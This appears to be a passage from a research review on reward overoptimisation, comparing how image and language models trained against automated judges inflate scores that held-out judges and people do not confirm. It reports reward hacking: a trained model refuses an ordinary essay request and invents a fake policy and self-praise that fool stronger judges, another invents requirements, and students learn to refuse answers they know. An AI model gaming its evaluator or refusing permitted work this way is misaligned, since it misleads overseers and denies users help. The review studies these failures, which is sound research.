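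The peak gold scores in their experiments followed this pattern closely, for both best-of-N and sampling from the tilted distribution. For the smallest proxies, a plain $\log M$ fitted about as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. They did not test reinforcement learning. They compare reward optimisation to picking the best of many normal draws with noisy feedback, which is close to the normal model above.

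### Why one point on the curve is not enough

Every method has a setting that controls how hard it optimises, such as N, $\lambda$, the guidance strength or the number of training steps. A comparison at one setting per method can therefore test one method before its peak and another after it.

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained an image generator on CLIP alone to motivate their own method. They tracked its scores from two human-preference models, HPS and HP, as percentage changes from the base model:

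| Training step | CLIP (optimised) | HPS | HP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | +3.40% | −0.08% | −0.05% |
| 300 | +6.56% | −2.58% | −1.00% |
| 400 | +7.27% | −2.78% | −4.38% |

A paper that stopped training at step 200 could report a better match to the prompt with almost no drop in preference scores. Between steps 300 and 400, CLIP rose by less than one percentage point while HP fell by more than three. The preference models are imperfect measures of quality, but the table shows how much the conclusion depends on when training stops.

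KL divergence is a useful horizontal axis for plotting a single method, but a poor one for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimise. Some changes to a model increase its KL divergence without affecting the reward, while a small, targeted change can affect the reward a lot.

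A better plot puts the optimised reward on the horizontal axis and a held-out judge's score on the vertical axis, with one curve per method. Readers can compare the methods' judge scores at the same reward, or compare their highest judge scores. If researchers use this judge to find each curve's peak, they need another held-out judge to evaluate the final result.

### Inflated scores and wrong rankings

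An optimised reward can exaggerate every method's gain and still rank the methods correctly. If half of every gain is real, a method that gains 2.0 reward points improves quality by 1.0 and one that gains 1.5 improves it by 0.75, so the first method is still correctly ranked higher.

Ranking methods by reward can put them in the wrong order when they turn reward into quality at different rates. Suppose one method raises reward by 2.0 and another by 1.5, but only 30% of the first gain is real, compared with 60% of the second. Their quality gains are then 0.6 and 0.9, so the method with the lower reward is better. The rates are likely to differ because each kind of method exploits errors in the reward in its own way.

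Best-of-N can only choose among outputs that the base model already produces, so a reward error that affects one output in a million will almost never matter at N = 16. Reinforcement learning can make such outputs common, because each update starts from the model that the previous update produced. A rare output that scores well becomes more common, appears in more training batches, and becomes more common again.

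Gradient methods depend on the reward's slope as well as its value. Suppose quality is a single number $x$, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the reward adds a small error, $0.1\sin(100x)$, to it. The error hardly affects best-of-N, since its variance is 0.005, compared with 1 for quality. But the error's slope reaches 10, while the slope of quality is 1. Gradient ascent in small steps therefore stops at a nearby local maximum of the reward, and most of the reward it gains is error. An image has many thousands of pixel values, so many such errors can add up to a large gain in reward.

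Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, also compare this to adversarial attacks, where tiny changes to an image fool a classifier. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with gradients from HPSv2 and measured sharpness as the drop in HPSv2 score under a small, worst-case change to each image. During training, sharpness correlated negatively with PickScore (−0.802) and ImageReward (−0.669). That fits the explanation, but anything else that changed steadily during training could produce a similar correlation, and their own method works by reducing sharpness. Guidance can also overshoot because it is estimated from a finite number of samples, which *Are we really tilting?* (2026) identifies as a cause of some reward hacking.

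Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example small enough to calculate exactly. A generator has five possible outputs. The reward is roughly right about the three common ones and badly overrates two rare ones. Wahi's probabilities and scores give these averages:

| Method | Optimised reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Best-of-9 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
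| Tilted distribution, $\lambda = 6.2$ | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Restricted reweighting | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Tilted distribution, $\lambda = 20$ | 0.92 | 0.40 |

Restricted reweighting, a rough stand-in for editing a prompt, can only shift probability along one fixed feature of the outputs. It reaches the same reward as best-of-9 but with lower quality, so the difference in quality comes from the method. The tilted distribution at $\lambda = 20$ has the highest reward and the lowest quality of the four optimised versions, but this is due to the strength of the tilt, since at $\lambda = 6.2$ it nearly matches best-of-9.

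A model that stays close to the base model can still become more likely to produce outputs the reward overrates. In another of Wahi's examples, the base model has three equally likely outputs, and the reward overrates one of them. A shift of only 0.013 nats raises that output's probability from 33% to 40%, while a different, larger shift of 0.28 nats lowers it to 15%.

These differences also appear in experiments with language models. When Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning and best-of-N at the same proxy score, best-of-N had the higher gold score at first, but reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak. They also found that adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence with no measurable gain in gold score, so ranking the runs by proxy score would have favoured the penalty. They caution that this result may depend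 on the training settings.

The choice of reward model can cause a similar reversal. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares three reward models in best-of-N sampling with N up to 405. The standard model produced the highest normalised proxy scores but the lowest gold scores. The paper's own reward model produced the highest gold scores.

*Explore or Converge?* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) partly avoids the problem by training several image methods, including its own, to the same aesthetic score and then comparing them on 12 other metrics. No method can win simply by optimising the aesthetic score harder. But the comparison covers only one point on each method's curve, and a different target score could change the order, as Gao and colleagues' crossing curves show.

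## In image generation, how much of the gain survives other judges?

A gain transfers if scores from judges other than the optimised reward also rise. In image generation, this depends mostly on what the reward measures and how long training runs. Training on a reward for one narrow skill, such as drawing legible words, tends to improve that skill but lower overall quality. Training on a reward based on human preferences usually raises scores from other preference models too, though often by less, and the images can develop faults that none of these models penalise. Nearly all of the evidence comes from researchers testing their own method or reward model.

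### Readable text and worse pictures

In *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tuned FLUX.1 to draw the words a prompt asks for. Their reward, which has a maximum of 1, comes from optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads the text in an image. They compared Flow-GRPO with their own method, GDRO, which learns from groups of images generated before training starts.

They then showed 21 people 20 sets of four images, one from each model in the table below. For each set, participants picked a winner on text accuracy, match to the prompt and general quality, but they could also declare a tie among the three tuned models.

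| Model | OCR reward | Text accuracy votes | Prompt match votes | Quality votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1, untuned | 0.58 | 1.9% | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| Flow-GRPO, step 160 | 0.87 | 3.8% | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, step 400 | 0.95 | 6.2% | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 5.5% | 33.1% | 33.8% |
| Tie among tuned models | | 82.6% | 13.8% | 7.1% |

The improvement in text was real, with only 8 of 420 votes on text accuracy going to the untuned model. But people mostly saw no difference in accuracy between a reward of 0.87 and one of 0.95, so the last part of Flow-GRPO's gain was almost invisible to them, and it came with a large loss of quality. Flow-GRPO had learned to make the words bigger and straighter, which helps the OCR software, until they crowded out the rest of the picture. In one example, the software scored slanted text at only 0.50, although a person could read it correctly.

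The vote shares exaggerate the decline somewhat, because two of the four images in each set came from Flow-GRPO and anyone who liked its style had to choose between them. Even so, its two versions together received 26% of the quality votes, fewer than the untuned model alone. More seriously, Flow-GRPO was a rival to the researchers' own method, and they ran it with the smallest group and batch sizes that worked on FLUX.1. With only 20 sets of images, the near-tie between GDRO and the untuned model does not show that GDRO fully preserves quality.

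Scores from UnifiedReward, an automatic judge, showed the decline in prompt match later than human ratings did. When Flow-GRPO reached 0.87, UnifiedReward's prompt-match score rose slightly, from 3.26 to 3.29, although people already preferred the untuned model on prompt match. The score fell to 3.12 only at 0.95. UnifiedReward's style score fell at both stages.

Wang, Chen and colleagues also propose a "corrected score", which subtracts 3 from UnifiedReward's average, multiplies the result by the OCR reward and adds 0.2. This score ranks Flow-GRPO's step 160 above step 400, as people did when judging quality. But the ranking depends on subtracting 3. If they had multiplied the OCR reward by UnifiedReward's average, step 400 would have had the highest score of all four models. The corrected score also includes the optimised reward, so it can't serve as a held-out judge.

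### Narrow and broad rewards

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) compared GenEval, text accuracy and PickScore as training rewards in *GRPO-Guard*. Their method, also called GRPO-Guard, modifies GRPO training to limit how strongly each update can favour high-scoring images. They measured quality by dividing each model's HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward scores by the base model's scores and averaging the three ratios, which gives the base model a composite of 1.00.

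| Base model and method | Optimised reward | Its score, before and after | Composite | Composite with GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | GenEval | 0.63 → 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | Text accuracy | 0.58 → 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | PickScore | 21.5 → 23.1 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1, DanceGRPO | GenEval | 0.63 → 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
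| FLUX.1, DanceGRPO | Text accuracy | 0.60 → 0.90 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

With the standard methods, all four runs on a narrow reward lowered the composite, and the run on PickScore raised it. The sizes of these changes mean little because the scores have no natural zero. In the first row, ImageReward fell from 1.06 to 0.85, a ratio of 0.80. Adding 1 to every ImageReward score would leave its preferences unchanged but make the ratio 0.90. The directions are more reliable, since all three judges' scores moved the same way in every run with a standard method.

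Two choices probably made the contrast larger. Wang, Liang and colleagues left out the KL penalty that Flow-GRPO normally includes to limit reward hacking. They also computed the composite on PickScore's validation prompts, which favours the run trained on PickScore because the other two Stable Diffusion runs were trained on different kinds of prompts.

Training on PickScore also improved results on tasks outside the composite, raising GenEval from 0.63 to 0.67 and text accuracy from 0.58 to 0.64. Training on text accuracy, however, lowered GenEval to 0.52. Universal Guidance similarly lowered GenEval while raising ImageReward.

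Five scores rose in the PickScore run, but its sample images show signs of reward hacking, with nearly identical faces across random seeds and distorted body proportions. A judge that scores one image at a time can't detect that the same face appears in every portrait. Wang, Liang and colleagues also had people compare 100 pairs of images for each of two tasks, GenEval and text accuracy. People clearly preferred GRPO-Guard's images to those from the standard methods, but the comparison did not include the untrained models.

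### One training run, conflicting judges

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained Janus-Pro, a model that interprets and generates images. They used four rewards in separate runs: HPS, the Grounding DINO object detector, a fine-tuned multimodal model that scores whether an image matches its prompt, and HPS combined with the detector. They tracked eight scores over about 3,000 training steps.

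- The run on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered the detector's score and the prompt-match score. Hong and colleagues plotted only its first 1,200 steps because its scores began to collapse soon afterwards.
- The runs on the detector or the prompt-match scorer raised their own rewards but lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA, a measure of image quality.
- The run on HPS and the detector produced smaller, steadier gains.
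- PickScore, UnifiedReward and VQAScore, another measure of prompt match, did not rise consistently under any reward.

Training on HPS led to images with oversaturated colours, while training on the detector or the prompt-match scorer led to simple scenes built around single objects. All four runs produced structural artifacts, such as duplicated limbs and warped tennis rackets.

To find out why, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, each with artifacts in only one image, and checked which image each reward model scored higher. In the table, accuracy counts a tie as half correct.

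| Reward model | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| Prompt-match scorer | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |

With this many pairs, HPS's 53% is indistinguishable from guessing. The aesthetic score did worse than guessing, so optimising it could encourage artifacts. The detector and the prompt-match scorer gave most pairs equal scores, so training on them does little to encourage or discourage artifacts. When their scores differed, the clean image scored higher about three times out of four.

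These results suggest that training made the images worse, but the same paper's benchmark results are more favourable. In the WISE benchmark, GPT-4o grades images for consistency with the prompt (70% of the overall score), realism (20%) and aesthetic quality (10%).

| Training reward | 1B model, overall | 1B model, realism | 7B model, overall | 7B model, realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.278 | 0.355 | 0.469 | 0.547 |
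| HPS | 0.359 | 0.452 | 0.451 | 0.475 |
| Object detector | 0.329 | 0.410 | 0.469 | 0.517 |
| Prompt-match scorer | 0.370 | 0.475 | 0.485 | 0.580 |
| HPS and detector | 0.379 | 0.481 | 0.516 | 0.570 |

On the smaller, 1-billion-parameter model, every reward improved every WISE score, including realism. This is strong evidence that training improved the images and was not just narrow optimisation. The untrained model was probably so weak that training with any sensible reward fixed more faults than it introduced.

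The 7-billion-parameter model started from a much higher level. HPS training lowered its consistency and realism while raising its aesthetic score from 0.553 to 0.653. That run's scores also fell on two other benchmarks with automatic judges. These results are the paper's clearest evidence of reward hacking. The mixed reward did well on both model sizes, so the benchmarks don't justify judging all four runs equally harshly.

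### Grading every model with every reward

The studies above each test a few rewards, and the judges vary. In a more systematic crossed design, researchers train one model on each reward, then score every model with every reward. Comparing the scores separates how high a judge's scores are in general from how much higher they are for models trained on that judge.

In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared nine reward models on inpainting, the task of filling in a masked part of an image. They generated 16 candidates for each masked image and prompt. Each reward model scored all 16, and its highest- and lowest-scoring candidates became a preference pair for DPO training. Only the choice of pairs differed between training runs. The nine reward models then graded all the trained models, and GPT-4 served as an outside judge. They also trained a control model on randomly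 chosen pairs.

The table gives the gains over BrushNet, one of the two base models, on the BrushBench benchmark. It omits CLIPScore, VQAScore and Perception Encoder, which Shen and colleagues excluded from later analyses because these judges did not reliably give higher scores even to the models trained with them. The averages are calculated from the published scores. Gains are comparable only within a row.

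| Judge | Gain of its own model | Average gain of the five others | Gain of the ensemble model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 0.309 | 0.073 | 0.288 |
| PickScore | 0.121 | 0.036 | 0.096 |
| HPSv3 | 0.265 | 0.124 | 0.325 |
| Aesthetic score | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.060 |
| ImageReward | 0.174 | 0.176 | 0.320 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.026 | 0.038 | 0.062 |

The model trained on HPSv2 gained more than four times as much on HPSv2 as the others did on average, and the model trained on PickScore gained more than three times as much on PickScore. ImageReward and UnifiedReward showed no such advantage for the models trained on them. Among the single-reward models, the one trained on the aesthetic score scored highest on ImageReward.

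Transfer was strongest between related models. Training on the choices of HPSv3, the successor to HPSv2, raised the HPSv2 score by 81% as much as training on HPSv2's own choices. Training on PickScore's choices lowered the HPSv2 score. Shen and colleagues found that HPSv2 scores bright, detailed and vivid images higher, while PickScore scores dimmer and simpler ones higher.

A large gain on the optimised reward can come with only a small gain in GPT-4's grades. On GPT-4's 100-point scale, the BrushNet model trained on HPSv2 gained 0.5 points, compared with 3.3 for the one trained on PickScore and a loss of 0.2 for the random control. With FLUX.1 Fill as the base model, HPSv2 training gave the larger gain, 0.8 points compared with 0.3 for PickScore. Shen and colleagues attribute this reversal to style. They argue that BrushNet's images are already vivid and HPSv2 training makes them too vivid,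 whereas FLUX.1 Fill's images are plain and benefit from the change. Whether a reward's gain transfers to another judge can thus depend on the base model as well as the reward.

Saini, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) make a second crossed comparison in *MEND*, using stronger optimisation. Their method shifts an image along the reward's gradient only if the gain in reward outweighs a penalty for distance, then trains the generator to reproduce the shift. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately on PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2.1 and CLIPScore for 100 updates each. All 12 held-out scores (three per model) rose. On average, training on another reward raised a judge's score 58% as much as training on that judge did, with a range of 36% to 85%.

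That figure is too high, because the comparison used sampling settings that suit the untrained model badly. The untrained model scored 20.58 on PickScore with those settings, but 22.35 with the settings of the paper's main comparison. Six of the 12 held-out scores in the crossed table are below what the untrained model achieved with the better settings, so some of the transfer is probably quality that those settings would have given without training. In a stricter comparison, where both models used the better settings, training on PickScore raised all five held-out scores, including ImageReward from 0.83 to 1.32 and CLIPScore from 0.283 to 0.291.

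Results are less encouraging for SD-Turbo, which produces an image in a single step. *Drifting Preference Optimization for One-Step Generative Models* (2026) compares models trained on PickScore, CLIP, HPS or ImageReward, scoring each on all four rewards and the aesthetic score. Every model improved on its own reward, but 11 of the 16 held-out scores fell. For example, training on HPS raised HPSv2 from 35.80 to 39.42 but lowered PickScore from 21.88 to 21.13, though both model human preference. Gains often transfer between such models, but not reliably.

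### How long the gains last

In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a reward model that scores images in the generator's compressed internal format, which saves the computation needed to decode them into pixels. They used it to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and tracked the score from a held-out judge, PickScore, during training.

In training with gradients from the reward, PickScore rose along with the optimised reward for the first 150 steps. In longer runs, PickScore stopped rising or fell, while the optimised reward levelled off or fluctuated. By step 780 of a run with a faster version of Flow-GRPO, the model was adding people that the prompt had not mentioned and drifting towards an anime style. These step counts come from different algorithms, so we can't use them to identify a turning point.

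In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with FLUX.2-dev, a newer model, so the weakness is not limited to older generators. They trained it on PickScore and, separately, on their own reward model. In both cases the reward kept rising, but quality soon stopped improving and then declined.

The turning point can also differ between held-out judges. When *Reward Score Matching* (2026) optimised GenEval, CLIPScore rose but PickScore fell modestly late in training. Unlike PickScore, CLIPScore and GenEval measure only how well an image matches the prompt. In Saini and colleagues' crossed comparison, three of the four runs had some held-out scores that peaked and began to fall before update 100, though all finished above the untrained model.

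More training data can have the same effect as more steps. When Shen and colleagues increased the number of candidates or preference pairs chosen by HPSv2, the aesthetic score, ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore all improved, but GPT-4's grades fell sharply in the later stages. An evaluation using only the four reward models would have missed this drop. GPT-4 agreed with volunteers on 86% of 500 pairs, only moderately more than HPSv2's 82%, so its lower grades are a reason to have people judge the images but don't prove that the images got worse.

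These cases don't establish a common safe number of training steps. When FLUX.1 was trained to render readable text, it had lost about half its share of quality votes by step 160, while the reward was still rising.

### Whether combining rewards helps

Combining rewards usually helped when they had different weaknesses. In the SD-Turbo experiments, training on CLIP alone lowered PickScore, the aesthetic score and ImageReward, while training on PickScore alone lowered CLIP and HPSv2. Training on both raised all five scores, including the three that were held out. But adding the aesthetic score to PickScore lowered CLIP from 26.47 to 23.61 and HPSv2 from 35.80 to 31.38. PickScore and the aesthetic score both favour attractive images, so combining them did little to preserve prompt match.

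Shen and colleagues averaged the rankings from all nine reward models before choosing preference pairs. The resulting ensemble model gained nearly as much as the specialists on HPSv2 and PickScore, and more than they did on the other four judges in the table. Those judges were also used to choose its training data, so GPT-4's grades are better evidence. By those grades, across two base models and two benchmarks, the ensemble came second three times and never first. Its advantage is reliability, since training on PickScore alone gave slightly better results than the ensemble for BrushNet but worse results for FLUX.1 Fill.

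Training on more rewards does not guarantee higher scores from held-out judges. Saini and colleagues also trained a model on PickScore, HPSv2.1 and CLIPScore together for 300 updates. It scored higher than their 100-update run on PickScore alone on all three rewards, but lower on two held-out judges, HPSv3 (5.87 against 7.15) and ImageReward (1.28 against 1.32). The longer training may account for some of this decline.

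Averaging rewards also can't remove a fault that none of them penalizes. The mixture of HPS and the detector gave Janus-Pro its best overall WISE scores among the four rewards, but the images still had artifacts. Hong and colleagues therefore added a reward for avoiding artifacts, using about 200 example images to refine the instructions given to a vision-language model. It picked the clean image with 80% accuracy in their test. Adding it to HPS raised the 7B model's realism on WISE from 0.475 to 0.661, above the untrained model's 0.547, but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.653 to 0.582. GPT-4o graded both qualities, so the realism gain doesn't depend on the new reward's own scores.

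Ban and colleagues tested a combined reward with human judges. They trained a preference model on about 5 million votes from Arena, a public website where users compare images without knowing which model made them. They added checklists of what each prompt requires and, for some prompts, what the image should leave out. They also wrote detectors for known kinds of reward hacking, such as unrequested garbled text. When a detector finds a fault, the training cancels any positive preference reward for that image. Images earn no bonus for passing the detectors, so the generator can't raise its reward just by passing them.

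In blind votes on Arena, the trained FLUX.2-dev scored 1,202, compared with 1,133 for the base model. A 69-point lead corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. Ideogram-4 started higher and gained about 20 points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 53%. These results are the strongest evidence here that a gain survives outside judges, because the voters were real users who did not know which model they were favouring. However, Ban and colleagues work for the company that runs Arena and trained their preference model on earlier votes from the same site, so the gains might be smaller with a different group of people. The final models also average the weights of several training runs, so the votes don't show how much of the gain came from the combined reward.

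## In text generation, what happens when the training judge also grades the result?

A language model trained against a judge can reach almost the highest score that judge gives while its answers get worse. Researchers can detect this by grading the same answers with a stronger judge or an answer key. A stronger judge usually reveals the problem, but in one study two stronger judges also gave high scores to a trained model's useless answers.

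### Near-perfect scores from the training judge

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) adapted Gao and colleagues' gold-judge experiment to language-model judges. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of these scores, then used the small judges' scores as rewards to train Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B with GRPO. During each training run, both the small judge providing the reward and gpt-oss-120b graded the model's answers to 1,000 new prompts.

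Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, while the reasoning judges wrote out an analysis first. Liu and colleagues taught the reasoning judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, then trained them further on its scores.

With non-reasoning judges, the training judge's score climbed until most models reached the maximum of 9. The score from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell, and every model showed severe reward hacking by the end. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, raised the peak and delayed the fall but did not prevent it. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths tested.

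With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the training judge's score again approached 9. The score from gpt-oss-120b, the gold judge, also rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. With the smallest reasoning judge, which has 1.7 billion parameters, the gold score still declined, though less than with a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

### Answers that also misled stronger judges

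Despite the two rising curves, the answers show that the reasoning judges were not a success. One user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The Llama model trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge replied that platform policy did not allow it to write text. It then added a fake end-of-response marker, a note that the refusal was correct, and an invented policy banning this exact request. In its reasoning, gpt-oss-120b treated the policy as real and gave the answer 9 out of 9. Liu and colleagues found the same strategy throughout the 100 or so answers they inspected.

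The grading prompt already included an instruction to treat answers crafted to win high scores as very poor. Liu and colleagues rewrote the prompt several times, adding rules aimed at this strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still didn't detect it.

The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. In the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama model scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on harder prompts, which include programming and mathematics.

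A second Llama model, trained with a reasoning judge that compares two answers, scored 90.8% and 86.2% on the two sets, close to OpenAI's o3's scores. Without the benchmark's correction for style, it scored 99.2% and 97.2%. In its answers, the model invented requirements and then met them, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat the invented requirements as part of the user's request. The trained Qwen models scored lower, so scores this high may depend on the base model.

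GPT-4.1 was a held-out judge here, so holding out the judge doesn't guarantee a correct result. Reading a few answers would have exposed the problem.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports a similar result on school mathematics, where answers can be checked against a key. Gemma-3-12B was both the model being trained and the judge that supplied its reward. In one run, the share of its answers that it passed rose from 65.2% to 81.3%, while the share that were correct went from 24.2% to 23.4%. A separate judge, Qwen3-4B, accepted 35% of wrong answers before training and 62% after. The pass rate rose in three of five runs and fell in the other two, so self-grading does not always have this effect.

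### Accuracy on fixed tests is a poor guide

Before using a judge for training, researchers usually test how often it agrees with people or a stronger judge on a fixed set of answers. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, this agreement did not predict how training would turn out. The table shows agreement as Krippendorff's alpha times 100, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

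| Training judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Did the gold score keep rising? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| 14B, no reasoning, with grading criteria written by gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | No |
| 8B, reasoning, trained only on scores | 86.0 | No |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and scores | 85.9 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and scores | 89.3 | Yes |

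Training with the judge that had the highest agreement still led to reward hacking, while training with the one that had the lowest raised the gold score. The two successful judges were trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. One plausible explanation is that they also acquired its weaknesses, so answers that exploited the training judge worked on the gold judge too.

In a study of creative writing, the judges that did better on fixed tests usually did worse in training. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on votes for Reddit stories. The resulting model, their gold judge, agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then trained smaller judges on its choices. "Answer-Only" judges named the better story at once, while "Thinking" judges reasoned first. At every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters,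 the Thinking judges matched the gold judge's choices more often.

They then used the judges for online DPO, in which the model in training writes two new stories, the judge picks one, and the pair becomes training data. In seven of eight matched combinations of model size and judge size, the Answer-Only judge led to a higher peak rating from the gold judge. The exception was the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of direct comparisons.

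Five of the eight leads have 95% intervals entirely above zero, but these come from resampling the recorded comparisons, so they don't include variation between training runs. The result also depends heavily on the gold judge. Raychev and colleagues had a different judge, Qwen3-235B, compare stories from the peak checkpoints in two of the eight settings, and it chose the Answer-Only story in 42 of 80 comparisons. The gold judge's Elo leads in those settings, 135 and 269 points, would predict about 60 wins. They call this check inconclusive, but it suggests that the gold judge's ratings overstate the lead. In one of the two settings, 94% of the Answer-Only stories began with the same line.

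Further training on the same task can also make a judge more accurate but less useful as a reward. A 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge reached 79.2% accuracy after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the writer trained with the 250-step judge was rated higher.

The two studies trained their reasoning judges differently, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether reasoning helps. Raychev and colleagues rewarded their Thinking judges only for the final choice, much like the judge in the third row of the table, which also led to reward hacking. In each study, the more successful judges also matched the gold judge in whether they reasoned before scoring, which gpt-oss-120b does and the 32-billion-parameter judge does not. Raychev and colleagues suggest that their Answer-Only judges may share preferences with the gold judge, but did not test this. If so, part of each result reflects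 similarity to the gold judge rather than better answers.

### What carries over to new questions

Factual questions allow a more direct test, because researchers can compare the judge's verdicts with the truth. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two student models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know", in 814 training runs. An answer earned a reward of 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. Most of the judges were open models about the same size as the students, and they received the question and the student's answer but no reference answer.

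When a judge accepted a wrong answer, the student memorised it for that question only. On training questions, judges accepted their own students' wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. Testing on new questions therefore removed most of this inflation, which it did not do for best-of-N.

New prompts did not help in Liu and colleagues' study because a fake policy or a note of self-praise can be added to almost any answer. Yue and Vance found the same with length. When they rewarded long answers, the students also gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

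Correct verdicts also carried over poorly to new questions. Even students trained with the answer key were no better at choosing which new questions to answer than the untrained student was when it sampled 32 answers and abstained where they disagreed. The best graders' knowledge added only about one corrected answer per hundred questions.

Rejections concentrated on one kind of question did carry over. At its default threshold, a judge based on Qwen3.5-9B accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained students' answers, and its students learned to answer nearly everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 35%. The judge then rejected many correct answers about capitals of former states. For example, it gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being correct for the Roman Republic, but the new threshold was about 98%.

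To measure the effect, they asked the trained students for the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day states, none of which had appeared in training. They counted how often the students answered "I don't know" when asked for a capital they had known before.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Former-state capitals known before training | 187 | 149 |
| Refused after training with the strict Qwen3.5-9B judge | 98% | 82% |
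| Refused after training with each of four strict judges | 89–98% | 53–82% |
| Refused after random rejections, at the same overall abstention rate | 50% | 19% |
| Refused after training with the answer key | 2% | 0% |
| Present-day capitals refused, four strict judges | 1–6% | 3–5% |

The student models could still name most of the capitals they had refused to give. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right answer for 95% of these capitals and Qwen for 90%.

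Twelve of the 750 training questions caused most of the loss. They asked about former-state capitals, and the student had answered them correctly. Yue and Vance copied one judge's rejections, then changed the verdicts on those 12 by hand. Llama refused 31% of the former-state capital questions in the test when none of the 12 were rejected, 85% when four were, and 97% when all were. Qwen refused 15%, 41% and 76% in the same three cases.

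The loss under strict judges therefore occurred in both students, and also in a second category, questions asking which country something is in. At a more lenient threshold, where a judge accepts as many answers as the answer key does, the evidence comes mainly from Llama. With two of the four judges, it lost 38% and 42% of the former-state capitals. Its overall reward, recalculated with the true answers, stayed at 81 to 82 out of 100, about the same as with the default threshold, so the loss did not show in the overall figure. Under the strict Qwen3.5-9B judge, the overall reward fell from 80.7 before training to 69.0.

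The training judge's score would hide even the larger loss. If the judge rejects a correct answer, that answer earns 0, while "I don't know" earns 0.5. A student that replaces such answers with "I don't know" would therefore score higher, even though it gives fewer correct answers.

### What juries and reference answers changed

A majority vote of five judges did not solve the problem. The jury distinguished right from wrong answers better than any single member did, but when Yue and Vance made it equally strict, Llama still refused 95% of the questions about former-state capitals and Qwen refused 85%. The judges tended to reject the same answers. When one of four judges rejected a right answer from the main training set, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time.

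A less strict jury might do better. Yue and Vance calculated that such a jury would reject only two to four of the 12 important training examples, compared with four to eight for single judges that accept as many wrong answers. They did not train a student with this jury.

At the default threshold, showing the Qwen3.5-9B judge the reference answer reduced refusals to zero in both students. But with a stricter threshold, at which this judge accepted only 35% of answers, Llama again lost more former-state capitals than random rejections would explain. A reference answer can't help if the threshold makes the judge reject answers that match it. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger judge, also caused no refusals, even without seeing the reference answers.

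Students could learn this task without a reference or a strong judge. Yue and Vance also rewarded each student for giving the answer that most of its own samples had agreed on before training, or for abstaining when too few agreed. On average, this came within 0.2 points of training with the answer key, and the students kept about nine in ten of the former-state capitals. It worked less well when the student was overconfident, as Qwen was on one set of questions.

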